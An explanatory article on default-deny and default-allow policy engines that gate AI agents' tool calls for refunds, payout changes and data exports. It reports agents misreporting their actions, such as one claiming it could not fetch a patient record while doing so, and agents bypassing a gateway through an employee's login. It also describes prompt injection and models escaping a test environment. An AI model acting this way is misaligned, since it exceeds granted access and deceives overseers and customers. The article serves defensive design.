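# Deny-by-default and allow-by-default policies for AI agents that handle money and customer data

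## AI agents, their tools and the rules that check them

An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. Companies have begun to give agents work such as answering customers, checking invoices and issuing refunds. They write a policy for each agent, which is a set of rules for which actions it may take. No policy covers every action, so each one has a default for actions that no rule covers. Deny-by-default blocks these actions, and allow-by-default lets them run. The default matters most where a mistake costs money or exposes personal data.

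### Why an agent needs a default

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes agents as systems that make decisions and act "with limited human supervision to achieve complex goals". That description also fits a good employee. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) shows the difference by comparing how an employee, an ordinary program and an agent process invoices. The employee checks each invoice against the purchase order and asks about anything odd. The program applies fixed validation rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. The agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses which tools to use, and adapts when information is missing.

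Suppose a company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and invoice processing depends on it. An employee would recognize the renewal as a new contract and take it to a manager. A conventional program would stop because nobody wrote code for renewals. An AI agent may infer that renewing serves its task and try to pay, and its limits may allow both the vendor and the amount.

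An ordinary program does only what its developers wrote, but an agent has no such built-in limit, so someone has to choose a default for it. Booth and colleagues asked industry how to establish "least privilege" (giving a system only the access its task requires) for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict at deployment. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a body within NIST, also asked for comments on the security of agents. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement that the established principles of computer security still hold but need adapting.

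### How a tool call reaches the payment system

An online retailer's customer-service agent might have five tools, which let it look up an order, read a customer profile, issue a refund, change a payout account (the account to which the retailer sends money it owes a customer) and export customer records. Looking up an order changes nothing. A refund moves money immediately. Changing a payout account redirects later payments, although it moves no money itself. An export can copy thousands of people's details out of the database in one step.

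The agent's language model can't do any of this by itself because it only produces text. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Function calling*, describes the usual sequence. The retailer's application sends the model the customer's message and a list of the available tools, with each tool's name, purpose and arguments. The model may respond with a tool call, a request to use one tool with the arguments filled in, such as "issue refund, order 4417, $120". The application, which is ordinary code, runs the refund function with those values and sends the result back. The model then replies to the customer or makes another tool call, and the cycle repeats until the task is done. Many companies connect agents to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for discovering and calling tools.

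A payment system checks a caller's credentials, the password, key or token that grants access, regardless of whether a person or a model decided on the refund. These credentials are often poorly managed. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, describes people who give agents their own logins, which may make it hard for a company to tell the agent from the human. Developers in a hurry give an agent a long-lived API key, a secret string that works for whoever holds it and gives access to the whole service instead of one function. Fisher and Galluzzo want agents to have their own identities, tied to the person or system they act for, with narrow credentials that soon expire.

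The retailer's agent needs a credential that the payment system accepts for refunds, but even a well-made one may work just as well for a refund ten times too large. As OpenAI's guide puts it, "A runtime credential is not task authority". Access also tends to grow. In IT Brew's *AI agents with access to your bank account and credit card*, Jordan Mauriello, chief technology officer of the IT company SHI, says that people open up permissions to solve a specific problem and then forget to lock them down again. Agustin Huerta of the software firm Globant says in the same article that few organisations give agents much freedom to act, and that most let them fetch records and draft summaries. Even that is a good deal of access when a retailer's database contains customer profiles.

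### An instruction in the prompt and a check outside the model

The easiest way to impose a rule on an agent, such as "never refund more than $500", is to write it into the prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with the conversation. Whether the agent follows the rule then depends on the model's reasoning each time. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) put an airline's written policy in an agent's prompt and found that 66.3% of its tool calls that changed something broke the policy, or 36.8% on a more lenient reading of the clause on customer confirmation. The model was small, and these figures may not apply to other models.

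An instruction is still useful because it can steer the agent away from forbidden requests before it makes them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tests outside enforcement on business rules "that prompts alone enforce unreliably", but it keeps the written policy in every agent's prompt, including those of agents with outside enforcement. OpenAI's guide similarly says that instructions can improve an agent's judgment, and that independent controls have to contain the damage when judgment fails.

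Deliberate attacks make this weakness worse. Prompt injection means planting text in material the agent reads, in order to make it act against its user's wishes. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) relates it to an old flaw in computing. Computers keep programs and data in the same memory, and attackers have long exploited cases where one can be mistaken for the other. The boundary between instructions and data is even less clear in a language model. The retailer's instructions, including any rules in the prompt, reach the model as text, as do the customer's complaint and a note attached to an order, and the model does not reliably separate commands from information. Anyone who can write to one of those sources can try to make the agent issue an unauthorised refund or export data without authorisation.

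That text cannot change a rule that sits outside the model. Software called a policy engine applies the rule by checking each tool call against the policy before the call runs. NIST's glossary distinguishes the component that decides from the one that enforces the decision. In the retailer's case, a gateway holds every tool call, sends it to the policy engine for a decision, and then forwards or drops it. Policy engines are now sold commercially. *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced one from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. It keeps the rules separate from the agent's code, so security and compliance staff can change them without changing the agent.

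AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that a model can't enforce its own limits because its plan can't be trusted. Checks inside each tool's code are more reliable, but they become hard to audit when spread across many tools. AWS has a product to sell, but the argument is much older than the product. Zhang and colleagues cite a 1975 paper by Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder for the principle of complete mediation, which requires a check on every access, not only the first. The enforcement AWS describes covers tool traffic that passes through its gateway, so it satisfies this principle only if the agent has no way around the gateway. An agent with access to a payment key, for example, could bypass it.

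### One refund, from message to decision

A customer logs in, writes that her headphones arrived broken, and asks for her $120 back. Her login produces a token, a signed record of who she is, which accompanies the requests the agent makes on her behalf. The model first calls the order tool. The policy engine finds a rule that lets customers see their own orders, so the gateway forwards the call. The database returns the order, which shows that she paid $120 by card and that the headphones were delivered eleven days ago. The model then makes a second tool call to refund $120 to that card.

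The gateway holds this call while the policy engine checks it against the rules. Suppose the retailer has adopted two of AWS's example rules, one permitting refunds below $500 and one forbidding refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The amount is small and the order is recent, so the engine permits the call. The application uses its own credentials to pass the refund to the payment system, and the model sends the customer a message that her money is on its way. Rules can also depend on the user. One example in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* permits refunds below $500 only when the user's name is John.

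Some of the facts the engine uses are more reliable than others. The customer's identity comes from the token, which the model cannot alter, but the amount comes from the model, which may have misread the order or followed planted instructions. A cap still blocks a request for $5,000, whatever the reason behind it. The 90-day rule is less dependable because, in AWS's example, the order date is also a value in the tool call, so a wrong date from the model could let an old order pass the check.

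One remedy is to compare the call with the company's own records. *LedgerAgent* (2026) describes a return in which the customer had paid with a gift card but wanted the $989.70 refunded to a Mastercard. The model proposed a call to do this. The gate checked the payment history from an earlier lookup, blocked the call and returned the reason to the model, which was that refunds must go to the original payment method or an existing gift card. The agent explained this to the customer, who objected but accepted the gift card, and the second refund call went through. A refusal can therefore correct an agent without ending the conversation, as long as it includes the reason.

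The policy engine cannot catch harm that involves no forbidden call. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a shop's support agent that read a customer's profile while handling a refund request. The agent noted in its planning that it should not reveal the profile's internal flags, but then told the customer that her profile showed "concerns about past refund behavior". A check on the profile tool would allow the agent to read the profile, which was part of its job, and would not examine the reply, where the leak occurred.

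### Two defaults and four outcomes

A deny-by-default policy refuses every tool call that no rule permits. An allow-by-default policy permits every tool call that no rule forbids.

The choice of default made no difference for the broken headphones, because a rule covered that case. Suppose instead that a customer has closed her old bank account and wants the $80 the retailer owes her paid into a new one. The agent proposes to change her payout account, but the retailer's rules cover orders, profiles and refunds, not payout accounts. Under deny-by-default, the engine blocks the change and the agent has to tell her that it cannot make it. If the policy is allow-by-default, the call goes through and her payout account changes immediately.

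Whether the policy should block or allow the action depends on whether the message came from the customer or from a thief who has her password. A wrongful refusal is a legitimate action that the policy blocks, and a wrongful permission is a harmful or unauthorised action that it allows. Rightful refusals and rightful permissions are the other two possible outcomes.

| Who is asking | The policy permits the change | The policy refuses the change |
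|---|---|---|
| The customer herself | Rightful permission: her $80 reaches her new account | Wrongful refusal: her $80 goes to a closed account, or nowhere |
| A thief with her password | Wrongful permission: the thief collects the $80 and whatever the retailer owes her next | Rightful refusal: the money stays where it was |

In both rows, the policy engine receives the same call, with the same tool, the same customer's token and a new account number. It cannot distinguish the two people, so either default gives them the same result, which is right for one and wrong for the other. Written rules also produce both kinds of error. The $500 cap blocks a $620 refund to an honest customer for a broken television, and it allows a $120 refund to someone whose headphones work.

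## What a default decides, and what it does not

A policy engine may not distinguish between refusing a $620 refund and refusing a change of payout account, even though the retailer has a rule about refunds and none about payout accounts. The refund rule permits refunds below $500, so it does not apply to a refund of $620. If no other rule applies, the default decides the refund, just as it decides the change of account.

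### The value returned when no rule matches

A policy contains permit rules and forbid rules, and each rule has conditions such as the tool, the user and the amount. A rule matches a tool call when the call meets all its conditions. The policy engine then turns the matches into one decision, allow or deny. AWS's AgentCore engine does this with Cedar, an open-source policy language that AWS developed. Cedar's documentation sets out the procedure, which amounts to three steps:

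1. If any forbid rule matches, deny.
2. Otherwise, if any permit rule matches, allow.
3. Otherwise, deny.

The default is the value in step 3, which the engine returns when no rule matches. Changing that value to "allow" makes the policy allow-by-default.

Let P be the calls that at least one permit rule matches, and F the calls that at least one forbid rule matches. Cedar allows the calls that are in P but not in F. If step 3 were changed, the engine would allow every call outside F. The permit rules would then have no effect, because calls that match only permit rules would be allowed anyway.

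When a policy engine has no rules, its default decides every request. AWS's *Policy authoring guide* notes that such an engine denies everything. If the retailer attached one to its gateway on Monday and wrote no rules until Friday, its agent could not look up any orders until then. With an allow-by-default engine, the agent could export the customer database during that time.

Cedar is also deterministic, so the same request, data and rules always produce the same decision, regardless of the order in which the engine considers the rules (Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues, 2024, *Cedar*). Standard Cedar is stateless too, meaning it considers only the current request. Each of ten $450 refunds therefore gets the same decision as a single one would, unless the company adds the extension described in AWS's *Temporal policies*, which supports rules about earlier actions.

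### A refund rule with a $500 cap

AWS's refund rule matches any call by a named user to the refund tool on a particular gateway, if the amount is less than $500. The example call in AWS's *Policy Overview*, for a refund of $450, meets these conditions.

Suppose the retailer's only rules are this one and its ban on refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The right user makes every call in this table.

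| Tool call | Permit rule | Forbid rule | Decision | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund $450, order 11 days old | Matches | No match | Allow | The permit rule |
| Refund $500, order 11 days old | No match | No match | Deny | The default |
| Refund $450, order 120 days old | Matches | Matches | Deny | The forbid rule |
| Change a payout account | No match | No match | Deny | The default |

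AWS's example mishandles a refund of exactly $500. AWS states the requirement as "$500 or less", but the rule tests for less than 500, so the refund matches no rule and the default refuses it.

The permit rule caps refunds at $500 only because the default refuses everything else. Under allow-by-default, the same rule would let a $50,000 refund through. A second permit rule can also raise the cap. If a colleague later permits managers to refund up to $2,000, the engine will allow a manager's $1,500 refund despite the first rule's $500 limit. A company that wants the limit to apply regardless of later permit rules has to write it as a forbid rule.

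Cedar's documentation calls a refusal by default an implicit deny and a refusal by a forbid rule an explicit deny. The engine lists the rules that determined each decision, and the list is empty for an implicit deny. The retailer's staff can search the log for empty lists to find cases they failed to anticipate, such as payout accounts. The search will also return the $500 refund, even though staff had considered large refunds and chosen a limit.

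### Rewriting an allowlist as a denylist

Suppose the retailer's agent has five tools, and its deny-by-default policy permits only the three on an allowlist: looking up orders, reading profiles and issuing refunds. An allow-by-default policy with the other two, changing payout accounts and exporting records, on a denylist of forbidden tools would give the same decision on every call to these five tools.

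For any fixed set of calls, a denylist of every call left off an allowlist permits exactly the same calls as the allowlist. Limits on amounts convert in the same way, so permitting only refunds below $500 becomes forbidding refunds of $500 or more.

The two policies differ only on calls that the rules don't cover. If a retailer adds a tool that issues gift cards and forgets to update its rules, a deny-by-default policy blocks the tool, while an allow-by-default policy lets the agent use it. This matters in practice because each new tool connected to the gateway adds calls that the rules don't yet cover.

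Rewriting rules by hand is error-prone even when U stays fixed. Cutler and colleagues built a tool that checks whether two sets of Cedar rules allow the same requests, by converting the question into a logical formula for an automated solver. In their example, a to-do-list application, one rule lets every user create lists and see the lists they own, and another forbids interns to create lists. A rewritten version puts the exception for interns inside the permit rule. The solver finds a request that only the original rules allow, in which an intern asks to see a list he owns. Cutler and colleagues report that these checks took about 75 milliseconds on average for their example applications.

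### When a permit and a forbid rule both match

Two rules match the $450 refund for the 120-day-old order and they disagree, so a separate conflict rule decides the case, not the default. In Cedar, forbid overrides permit when rules conflict. Cedar also denies by default, so its conflict rule and its default are easy to mistake for one feature. NVIDIA's *How authorization requests are evaluated* describes a service that separates them. The service denies a request when no permit rule applies, but the priority between permit and forbid rules is a setting.

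*eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), a policy language from the standards body OASIS, offers several ways to combine rules. One, deny-unless-permit, allows a call if any permit rule matches and otherwise denies it. Its counterpart, permit-unless-deny, denies a call if any forbid rule matches and otherwise allows it.

| Default | Forbid beats permit | Permit beats forbid |
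|---|---|---|
| Deny | Cedar: a call needs a matching permit rule and no matching forbid rule | Deny-unless-permit: a call needs only a matching permit rule, and forbid rules have no effect |
| Allow | Permit-unless-deny: any matching forbid rule blocks a call, and permit rules have no effect | A forbid rule blocks a call only if no permit rule matches |

Deny-unless-permit would allow the $450 refund on the 120-day-old order because the permit rule matches, even though the name sounds strict. A company that uses deny-unless-permit for all its rules cannot write an absolute prohibition.

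Cedar refuses by default any request that no rule permits. Forbid rules add protection against permit rules that turn out too broad, as AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* explains. If the retailer forbids exports of customer records today, a permit rule that someone writes next year for "all reporting tools" cannot accidentally allow those exports.

### Errors and outages

A default applies when a working policy engine has checked every rule and found no match. If the engine crashes or takes too long, the gateway gets no answer and needs a separate setting for what to do. A gateway that fails closed blocks the call, and one that fails open lets it through. Saltzer and Schroeder called deny-by-default "fail-safe defaults" in 1975, which makes it easy to confuse the default with the failure setting.

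Either default can go with a gateway that fails open or one that fails closed. If the retailer has a deny-by-default policy and a gateway that fails open, then during an outage the agent can do anything its tools allow, including actions the forbid rules cover. With an allow-by-default policy and a gateway that fails closed, an outage stops even order lookups. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization* describes an agent framework that fails closed in a related situation, denying every tool call if it cannot establish who the user is.

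A single rule can fail even when the engine works. The 90-day rule, for example, needs an order date, and a tool call might arrive without one. Cedar skips any rule that produces an error and decides using the rest. Skipping a permit rule can only lead to more refusals, but skipping a forbid rule can let a call through. If the order date is missing, Cedar skips the 90-day forbid rule, the permit rule for refunds below $500 still matches, and the refund goes out.

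One Cloud Please's *Cedar* (2023), a post on a software engineer's blog, describes a similar failure. A permit rule let everyone connect to any part of a system, and a forbid rule blocked access to the administrators' part unless a field showed that the request came from the administrators' network. For other requests, the application left the field out instead of setting it to false. The forbid rule then produced an error, Cedar skipped it, and outsiders could connect to the administrators' part.

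Cedar's designers considered denying every request that triggers an error. They rejected the idea because an application that works well with 100 rules might start refusing everything when someone adds a faulty 101st. Companies that prefer refusal can still have their application treat any error as a denial, because the engine reports errors along with its decision. They can also catch many errors earlier by checking their rules against a schema, a description of the fields that each request may contain.

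XACML handles the problem by giving the engine four possible answers. Besides "permit" and "deny", it can return "not applicable" if it found no rule for the request, or "indeterminate" if an error prevented a decision. OASIS's *Attribute-Centric Authorization Language (ACAL) Version 1.0* (2026), a draft that develops XACML further, keeps all four.

The extra answers change what happens to the refund with no order date. Under XACML's deny-overrides procedure, a matching permit rule and a failed forbid rule together produce "indeterminate" if the forbid rule marks the date as required. A deny-biased gateway runs only calls that receive a "permit", so it blocks the refund. A permit-biased gateway blocks only calls that receive a "deny", so it pays the refund. Both treat "not applicable" like "indeterminate", so one setting controls both the default and the response to errors.

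Deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny also treat a rule that fails to evaluate as one that did not match, because they return only permit or deny. Under permit-unless-deny, if a forbid rule fails to evaluate, the call runs unless another forbid rule stops it.

OASIS strongly recommends denying a request when the result is "not applicable", meaning that no rule matches it, but notes that many web servers allow it. Allowing unmatched requests is safe only if the rules recognise every way of writing a forbidden request. This is hard with web addresses, because a percent sign and a number can stand for a letter. A rule that forbids "/export" may not match "/%65xport", although the server will deliver the same page.

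### Least privilege and the contents of the list

The default also does not determine how much the rules permit, so a deny-by-default policy can still be very permissive. Two retailers can both deny by default while one permits only order lookups and the other permits all five tools, including the one that exports every customer's details.

Least privilege is a standard for judging the list, and Cedar's security guidance treats it as a separate duty. The engine blocks anything without a permit rule, but the people who write those rules have to keep them narrow. An allow-by-default policy could meet the same standard if its denylist covered everything the agent did not need, but only until someone connected a new tool that the agent had no use for.

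### Strong and weak permission

The philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright drew a related distinction between weak and strong permission in *Norm and Action* (1963), a work on deontic logic (the logic of rules) that predates these policy languages. An agent has weak permission to do something if no rule forbids it. It has strong permission if whoever makes the rules has also considered the action and decided to allow it.

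The customer-service agent has strong permission to refund $120 for the headphones because the retailer wrote a rule that allows it. It has only weak permission to change a payout account because no rule forbids or allows the change. Deny-by-default requires strong permission for an action to run, while allow-by-default requires only weak permission.

Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin used a similar distinction in *Normative Systems* (1971) to examine the maxim that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The maxim is trivially true if "permitted" means weak permission, which is just the absence of a prohibition, but it can be false if "permitted" means strong permission, because the rulemakers may never have considered the action. On this view, a set of rules can have gaps, and closing them takes a further decision, such as a default. A "not applicable" result in XACML means there is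 such a gap, which the gateway has to close.

The same reasoning applies to refusals. If Cedar denies a request to change the payout account only because no rule permits it, the retailer has not prohibited the change, and one new permit rule would be enough to allow it. An explicit deny would still block the change after that rule was added. The difference also affects what the agent should tell the customer. After an implicit deny, "I can't change that for you here" is accurate, but "our company doesn't allow that" would be false if staff change payout accounts by telephone every day.

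### A wildcard in a deny-by-default policy

In Cedar, a permit rule that leaves the user, the action and the resource open matches every request. A policy with this rule still has "deny" in step 3, so it is deny-by-default by definition. But P now contains every call, so no call reaches step 3, and the engine allows everything outside F, as an allow-by-default engine would. The definition is still correct, but it describes only the engine's last step, not the behavior of the whole policy. A more practical test is to add a harmless new tool without writing a rule for it, and see whether the agent can use it.

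Narrower wildcards are harder to notice. One of AWS's example policies permits every logged-in user to view a model's results and forbids viewing them when the request's sensitivity field is "high". The policy still denies any tool it doesn't mention, but it is in effect allow-by-default for this tool's results. Every logged-in user could view a result labeled "restricted", or "High" with a capital letter, because the forbid rule only matches "high".

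Companies can also create wildcards by accident. Cedar's security guidance describes a program that builds rules by joining pieces of text, including text from a user. A hostile user can enter text that ends the rule early and comments out the remaining conditions, leaving a rule that permits anyone to do anything. Automated checks can catch some overbroad rules. Cutler and colleagues describe a validator that warns when a rule would apply to every possible request, and AWS's authoring service flags rules it classifies as too permissive.

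### An agent with an employee's credentials

Suppose an employee runs the support agent on her own computer, where it can use a web browser that is logged in to the payment system under her account. The retailer's gateway denies by default and has no rule for payout accounts. If the agent changes the payout account through the browser, the gateway never receives a tool call and the policy engine makes no decision.

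The policy's deny-by-default rule applies only to calls that reach the engine. For all other calls, the agent has the same access as the employee.

The same credentials can cause trouble even when every call goes through the gateway. A company might permit a general tool such as "run a database query" and let the application execute each query with the employee's full access. One permit rule then covers both looking up a single order and copying the whole customer table. A rule could check the query's text to distinguish the two, but Cedar can only compare text with simple patterns, and a query can be written in many ways.

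### Two systems with opposite defaults

A refund often has to pass two systems. The gateway may deny by default while the payment system accepts any request with a valid credential. This arrangement is probably common, since, according to OASIS's 2026 draft, computing platforms usually come with the widest possible privileges and customers have to restrict them. If both systems must approve a call, one deny-by-default system is enough to stop a call that neither has a rule for, whichever system checks it first. But if the agent can reach the payment system by two routes, it can do whatever the more permissive route allows.

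The system that receives a policy decision can also ignore it. AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the policy engine evaluates every request and records its decision, but the gateway does not act on it. A company can use this setting to see how its rules would treat real traffic before it enforces them. In the meantime, the gateway lets every call through, including those the log records as denied, whether by default or by a forbid rule.

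AWS uses the name LOG_ONLY for two settings. One applies to a single rule, so the engine logs the rule's results without enforcing them, while the other rules and the default continue to work. The other applies to the whole engine, so an administrator who wants to try out one new refund rule and changes this setting by mistake switches off the $500 cap, the 90-day limit and the default together.

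## The argument for refusing what no rule permits

Deny-by-default is about sixty years old. In 1965 E. L. Glaser was helping to design Multics, a system that let many people share one computer, and he proposed that access to a file should depend on permission instead of exclusion. Saltzer (1974), in *Protection and the Control of Information Sharing in Multics*, published the reasoning. Saltzer and Schroeder repeated it a year later under the name "fail-safe defaults" and credited Glaser. The argument runs as follows:

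1. In any large system, the people who write the rules will fail to consider some cases properly.
2. A refusal leaves the system in a safe state.
3. People soon notice and correct a wrongful refusal, while a wrongful permission may go unnoticed.
4. Therefore the system should refuse whatever no rule permits.

One argument for deny-by-default is that people notice mistakes in the rules sooner. If the retailer misspells the refund tool's name in a permit rule, deny-by-default blocks every refund and customers complain the same day. If it misspells the export tool's name in a forbid rule under allow-by-default, the agent can still export customer records and everything appears to work.

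Saltzer also thought that the default affects how designers think. Under deny-by-default, they have to justify each permission instead of each prohibition.

Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and Multics broke this one. A user could give a whole project access to a file and exclude one member, but anyone who joined the project later got access automatically. Saltzer admitted the violation in a footnote and defended it, arguing that listing every other member would be clumsy.

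### Cases that nobody considered

Agents make it harder to consider every case, because they can combine tools and input values in ways that nobody planned. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools in total, 176 of which could change something. A single tool may accept thousands of values.

Even careful policy writers leave gaps. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote deny-by-default policies for agents in retail, airline and telecoms customer service. They needed 45 rules for 43 tools, and the rules covered only the parts of the written policies that a check on tool calls can enforce. In a separate test with simulated attacks, 13% of the calls their engine blocked used tools whose effects it could not model, such as a shell, which runs any command the agent types. Nobody can list every harmful shell command,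 so an allow-by-default policy has to forbid the shell or let some harmful commands through.

Rule writers overlook harmless actions too. Yu and colleagues describe a retail rule that blocked certain tools until the agent had identified the customer. The blocked tools included the two that look up a customer by email or by name and zip code, so the agent could not have identified anyone. A repair step found the deadlock and exempted both tools.

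Gaps in the rules are therefore a reason to refuse by default only if wrongful refusals do less harm than wrongful permissions or are easier to find.

### When a refusal is safe

In *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle for building security*, the security researcher Massacci argues that the safety of a refusal depends on an assumption Saltzer and Schroeder never stated, that people use the system to get information. He reconstructs their reasoning in three steps: having no access is a safe state, a user whose request fails stays in that state, and a failed request is therefore safe.

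This works for information. If Alice can read one file and the system refuses her another, she still has the first and is no worse off. Massacci finds the assumption in the 1975 paper, which defines access as the ability to use stored information. All but one of the examples in its discussion of general principles concern access to information, and the exception is about people entering and changing their own data.

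The reasoning can fail when someone needs to control a process that is already running. Massacci's first example is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, whose internet connection came under attack. The heaters kept restarting to try to restore the connection until the heating went off. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand. Massacci asks what would have happened if the software had also refused manual access.

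Massacci also discusses the Boeing 737 MAX that crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots tried to take control back from the anti-stall software, which was acting on faulty sensor readings. Nine seconds later the software overrode them, and the plane dived. He compares this to a refused request for administrator rights. The comparison is loose, because the anti-stall software did not check anyone's permissions. In both of his examples people needed more control to be safe, but neither is a failure of deny-by-default, because neither involves a request that no rule covered.

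Massacci doesn't recommend allow-by-default instead. He imagines a pilot on the ground who could take over by satellite when an aircraft is in trouble, and notes that a terrorist might try to do the same. He leaves open when denying control is safe.

### Stolen cards, fraudulent payments and deadlines

Money can also keep leaving an account after the policy engine refuses a request. If the engine refuses an ordinary refund, the retailer still has the money and can pay it tomorrow. But suppose a customer discovers at 2 a.m. that someone has stolen her card, and asks her bank's agent to freeze it. If no rule permits the agent to freeze cards, the engine refuses and the thief can keep spending. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?* describes a similar scenario, in which a few small purchases make a card's activity look normal and nearly $50,000 is gone by 3 a.m.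 while the cardholder sleeps.

Payments that a company has already scheduled raise the same problem. An agent that checks invoices might find that a supplier's bank details changed yesterday and that $40,000 will go to the new account at noon. Without permission to hold the payment, the agent can only leave a message, and the money may go to a thief before anyone reads it. US consumers reported losing $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, according to Federal Trade Commission figures in American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Perhaps few of those losses involved agents, but they give an idea of how much is at stake in stopping payments.

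A legal deadline can make an ordinary refund urgent. If the law gives a retailer fourteen days to refund a cancelled order, an agent's refusal on the thirteenth day is harmless only if someone else issues the refund by the fourteenth.

In the card and invoice cases, the danger comes from an existing permission. The card still works and the payment is already approved, so refusing to intervene leaves the thief's access in place. This can happen with information too, so Massacci's line between information and control is slightly wrong. If a key to the customer database leaks, refusing to cancel it leaves the records exposed. A better test is whether the harm will continue or begin if nobody acts.

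A refusal can also do damage if it comes halfway through a task. Liu and colleagues give the example of a request to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. Models cancelled the flight first, found no suitable alternative, and then reported the problem, which left the traveller with no flight. A policy that permitted cancellations but not bookings would strand the traveller in the same way, although no policy engine caused the failure in this example.

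### US banks and their own agents

Some US banks are restricting their own agents and preparing for the possibility that they will have to switch one off. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (November 2026) describes new limits at several large and mid-sized banks. The banks were reacting to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No bank had suffered a similar incident.

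Four unnamed sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what their internal agents could reach, for example by separating them from critical systems. Two said banks were restricting agents' credentials and permitted activities, and one said banks were limiting how long agents could keep working. A German version of the story, Reuters' *Insider*, adds that agents now have access only to the systems and data they need for their task, a principle known as least privilege.

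Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents*, a longer version of the same account, quotes Naresh Raheja, a former bank regulator, as saying that agents can behave after deployment in ways that testing did not reveal. This supports the claim that rule writers will miss some cases. JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, is also quoted as saying that the bank won't let in "just any outside agent", which comes close to deny-by-default because outside agents need the bank's approval. The limits on internal agents could be used with either default.

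Four sources also said that banks were reviewing kill switches, which disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems. Using one amounts to refusing everything the agent might do, which isn't always safe. One source in the Hindustan Times version said banks are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, because shutting down an agent can disrupt operations. If a bank disconnects an agent that checks payments for fraud, the bank must hold the payments, let them through unchecked, or check them with a backup process.

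The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that US supervisors are emphasizing kill switches and asking banks about exit strategies. Banks may not be ready. When Wolters Kluwer, an information company, asked 230 US banking professionals where their bank was least prepared for AI risks, 34% chose kill-switch protocols. American Banker's headline, *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, overstates this result. It adds in the 38% who chose reporting AI failures to regulators, and a bank that is poorly prepared to use a kill switch may still have one. Corporate Compliance Insights reports that few banks can say who has the authority to stop an AI system when it goes wrong.

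### Who notices a refusal

On a system like Multics, the person who wanted a file often saw the wrongful refusal herself and could complain. When a customer uses an agent, the policy engine sends the refusal to the agent, so the customer may never see it.

The agent may give up. *FAMA* (2026) lists agent failures such as stopping after a difficulty without trying alternatives and ending a conversation with tasks unfinished.

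Other agents keep making the same call. Sankar and colleagues found that this often happened when the engine returned only a notice that a call had not run. When the notice also included the broken rule and a hint, agents repeated blocked calls less often and recovered 9.1% of denied actions instead of 5.5%. These figures are low partly because many of the denied actions broke the policy and should not have gone through in any form. The explanations improved task success for four of the five models, but the largest did worse with them. *Environment Steering* (2026) describes a system that also specifies which data the agent should use when it revises the call.

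An agent may also try another route, such as a browser logged in under an employee's account. Liu and colleagues tested 17 models on eight kinds of situation in which an agent should stop and either refuse or ask for clarification. One kind involved broken tools, and an agent failed if it worked around the broken tool or claimed to have finished. They paired each task with a nearly identical one that the agent should complete, so an agent could not score well by always refusing. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

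Some agents ignore a refusal. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) tested six agents on questions that their search tool could not answer. When the tool refused instead of returning irrelevant passages, the rate at which three of the agents admitted they had no answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. Two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, admitted it only 3.2% of the time even after a refusal. Payments differ from answering questions because the engine would still block the call, but the agent could still tell the customer that her refund is on its way.

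Agents can also report refusals well. In an airline test by Yu and colleagues, a booking failed because of a formatting error, and the agent retried it without telling the customer. The gate blocked the retry because the customer's confirmation covered only the first attempt. The agent then told the customer that an automated policy gate had blocked the booking, and transferred them to a human, including a note that named the rule.

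People are also more likely to notice a policy's refusals when it refuses a lot. In one test, Sankar and colleagues let agents read data but change nothing, and success on legitimate tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%. A company would soon notice a drop like that. But a missing rule for payout accounts might affect only three customers a week, and if the agent apologizes to each one, the company may not look into it.

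Wrongful permissions are harder to notice. Galletti (2026) warns in *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* that when an agent takes an unexpected action to reach its goal, the resulting weakness may be hard to spot in real time. The agent's own account can also be misleading. In a case from *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), a user asked Google's Gemma-3-27B model to retrieve a patient's full record without an access request. The model replied that it could not do this, but according to the log, it retrieved the record in the same turn.

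The policy engine's log gives companies a better way to find wrongful refusals, because they are all among the calls marked "deny". Wrongful permissions are harder to find because they look just like the ordinary calls marked "allow". Someone still has to read the denials, and there may be many. Sankar and colleagues counted 24,461 stopped calls in their simulated attacks, and a few legitimate requests would be hard to find among so many. The log also has to be out of the agent's reach, which is why banks are separating activity records from their agents, according to the Hindustan Times version of the Reuters story.

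A wrongful refusal still has to be corrected after someone notices it. Saltzer warned that users will find ways around a single administrator who has to make too many decisions about access. For example, an employee tired of waiting for a new permit rule can give the agent her own login. Multics let individual users control some of their own permissions, partly to avoid this bottleneck.

### Permitting protective actions in advance

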